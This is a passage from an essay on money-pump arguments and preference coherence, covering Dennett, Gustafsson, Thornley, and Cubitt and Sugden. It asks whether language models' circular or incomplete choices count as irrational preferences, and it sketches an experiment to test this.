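Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns* treats beliefs and desires as patterns in behaviour, a position between treating them as inner objects and treating them as useful fictions. On this view, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data. "Circular preferences with some noise" and "three consistent characters, chosen at random" describe the network's answers to isolated offers equally well, but only the second description also predicts that the choices will become consistent when the character stays the same. By Dennett's standard, the case for attributing preferences to the characters is stronger than the case for attributing them to the network.

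Gustafsson defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options in one's mind if one were to compare them, which requires more than a pattern of choice. The ranking need not exist beforehand, just as a calculator does not store the answer to every sum. A language model also works out its answers when prompted, so it could have preferences in this sense. But if the model's character changes with each offer, its answers come from several rankings, and a cycle among those answers is not a cycle in any one ranking.

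Defining preference purely by behaviour makes it too easy to accuse something of irrationality. A vending machine that rejects coins would count as preferring a $1 note to $1.10 in coins. Money-pump arguments seem to require at least a disposition to rank the options themselves, regardless of how they are described or where they appear, and the same chooser must have that disposition from the first trade to the last. The chooser does not need consciousness or feelings, and it does not matter whether the disposition came from human text.

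### The case against circular preferences

Suppose someone prefers the £4 to the safer bet, the safer bet to the bolder one and the bolder one to the £4. A trader offers to swap their £4 for the bolder bet, then the bolder bet for the safer one, and finally the safer bet for the £4, charging 10p only for the last swap. Gustafsson points out that foresight can stop this money pump. The person can see that they would accept the last swap, so taking the safer bet would leave them with £3.90. Since they prefer the bolder bet to £3.90, they stop after the first swap and pay nothing.

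He therefore uses a different pump, in which the payment comes first. The person knows all of the following in advance:

1. They hold the £4, and the trader offers to end the trading at once for 10p.
2. If they refuse, the trader offers the safer bet for the £4. Accepting ends the trading.
3. If they refuse again, the trader makes one last offer, the bolder bet for the £4.

The person reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the bolder bet because they prefer it to the cash. The second offer is therefore a choice between the safer bet and the bolder one, and they would take the safer bet. So the first offer is a choice between £3.90 and the safer bet. They choose the £3.90 and pay the 10p, even though they could have kept the full £4 by refusing all three offers.

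This version also relies on a weaker assumption about foresight. Some pumps work only if people would still trust themselves to choose rationally after making an irrational choice, which is doubtful. Here the payment ends the trading, so the argument assumes only that people trust themselves at points they can reach without a mistake.

The argument also depends heavily on three other premises. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The second is that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on options already lost. The third is that if a set of preferences would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the first one is. Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument does not aim to show that circular preferences are likely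 to do any harm, so we cannot infer from it whether training would remove them.

A common objection is that the person could resolve to refuse every offer. Gustafsson answers that they would then have to turn down the bolder bet at the last offer while still preferring it, which is irrational. If the resolution changes that preference, the person escapes only by giving up the circular preferences. If they care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, they are giving weight to something that no longer matters, much as in the sunk-cost effect. This answer is fairly strong as an account of what a rational person would do, but a computer program could follow a rule to refuse every offer.

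*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) extends the approach to people who prefer known odds to unknown ones. Such people might rather bet on red than on black when an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The paper argues that, under general conditions, they will give up something they could have kept for free and get nothing in return. A dislike of vague odds might excuse the models' changed choices in Wang and colleagues' experiment with probability words. If this argument succeeds, that dislike would itself be open to exploitation, though it could still be a stable disposition.

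### Avoiding the pump without consistent preferences

Some writers on AI safety have used money pumps to argue that advanced AI systems will avoid needless losses and will therefore behave as if they maximised expected utility, which is like expected value but uses subjective values in place of sums of money. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that none of the theorems usually cited shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, but not that an agent who violates the conditions will lose anything.

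Thornley concentrates on completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still have no preference if the Boston trip cost $1. This is a gap in their preferences, because if they had been exactly indifferent, the $1 charge would have made them prefer Austin. A trader could try to exploit the gap by giving them the Austin trip in exchange for their Boston trip, then offering the Boston trip back for $1.

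According to Thornley, a person can avoid the loss by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Having given up the free trip to Boston, the person refuses to take the same trip for $1. Refusing doesn't go against any of their preferences, because they had none between the $1 trip to Boston and the trip to Austin.

The policy would conflict with a preference only if it ruled out an option worse than something already rejected when the only alternative was worse still. Both options would then be worse than the rejected one, and a person with foresight would have seen this and not rejected it. This proof assumes that preferences are transitive, so it does not cover the person with the £4. At the trader's last offer, the policy rules out the bolder bet, because that person likes it less than the safer bet they refused. The policy would let them keep their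 £4, but only by turning down a bet they prefer to the cash.

Thornley discusses one such policy, suggested by John Wentworth, under which an agent with gaps should trade only for something it definitely prefers. This avoids the loss in the Boston example. But if the trader would exchange the Austin trip for a trip to Boston with spending money, the person misses that improvement because they never make the first swap.

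Gustafsson's premise that lost options do not count rules out Thornley's policy, because the free Boston trip is gone by the time of the second offer. Thornley replies that claims about what is rational need different premises from claims about what machines will do. Even if it is irrational to consider lost options, an advanced system may do so, particularly if that prevents losses. This possibility is a serious problem for predictions based on money pumps.

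Readers of Thornley's post objected that it defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One suggested counting any result that links avoiding self-defeating choices to some form of consistency. Another asked for an example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that the post disputes a weaker claim than critics supposed, namely that every agent who cannot be described as maximising expected utility will choose a needlessly bad strategy in at least one situation. None of the cited theorems implies even this weaker claim. The dispute over the definition is mostly about wording, but the request for an example is reasonable.

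One comment on a related post, *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, suggests that an agent that avoids these pumps may pick a plan at the start and then behave as though its preferences were complete. If so, an observer would have to compare several runs to detect the gaps in its preferences. A language model that plays one consistent character per conversation would look much the same.

In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) prove that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Such behaviour can also meet a requirement they call maximal opportunism, so a chooser need not pass up every opportunity to be safe from pumps. They recover the usual kind of consistency only by adding two more conditions.

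Gustafsson discusses a similar idea, which he calls self-regulation. Self-regulating choosers avoid, where they can, any step that might lead to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. In the pump with the £4, they would refuse to pay the 10p. He objects that they would then expect to end up with the safer bet, which they like less than £3.90, and he builds a more complicated pump that works on them too. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replies that self-regulating choosers still avoid exploitation in the simpler pump, even if they are irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to whether circular preferences are rational. Both can be right, since someone can avoid exploitation and still have irrational preferences.

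### Imitation, dispositions and answer format

If a model is imitating people, its characters' irrational choices don't show that the network itself is irrational, just as a novelist who writes about a gambler falling for a money pump has not fallen for one. The character may be irrational, provided that the same character makes all the choices and knows in advance what they will be. The account's owner can lose real money whether or not the character is irrational. A character that notices the loss should react as the imitated person would, which might mean refusing to change, as Lichtenstein's student did. Training could also bring out a more careful character without correcting the old one.

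The charge of irrationality fits best if the model has a stable disposition, because the same chooser then makes every trade. But loss aversion alone, even if stable, does not create a cycle of preferences that a trader could exploit. The preference reversals in Claude Opus 4.7 and the three other models are better candidates. Even if they reflect stable dispositions, however, the experiment does not meet Gustafsson's condition that the chooser know the whole series of trades, because the choices were made in separate sessions.

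His pump with the payment first would make a better test. Researchers could look for a model with circular choices, describe all three offers to it in one prompt, give it a real balance to protect, and repeat the test with different wording, characters and option orders. A model that paid the 10p every time would be a good candidate for having irrational preferences in his sense. A model that refused might have consistent preferences or be following a policy like Thornley's. Its choices between the separate pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

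If the answer format produces the pattern, the model is closest to the vending machine. A trader could exploit its habit of accepting whatever the prompt lists first. Gustafsson treats outcomes as the same whenever a rational person would have to be indifferent between them, and a rational person would surely have to be indifferent to an item's place in a list. He would therefore reject a strict behaviourist's claim that the model consistently prefers first-listed items and gets one each time. Once position is ignored, the model has no ranking of the gambles that could be circular. Developers might remove the habit by shuffling the options during training, without changing the model's attitude to risk, if it has one.
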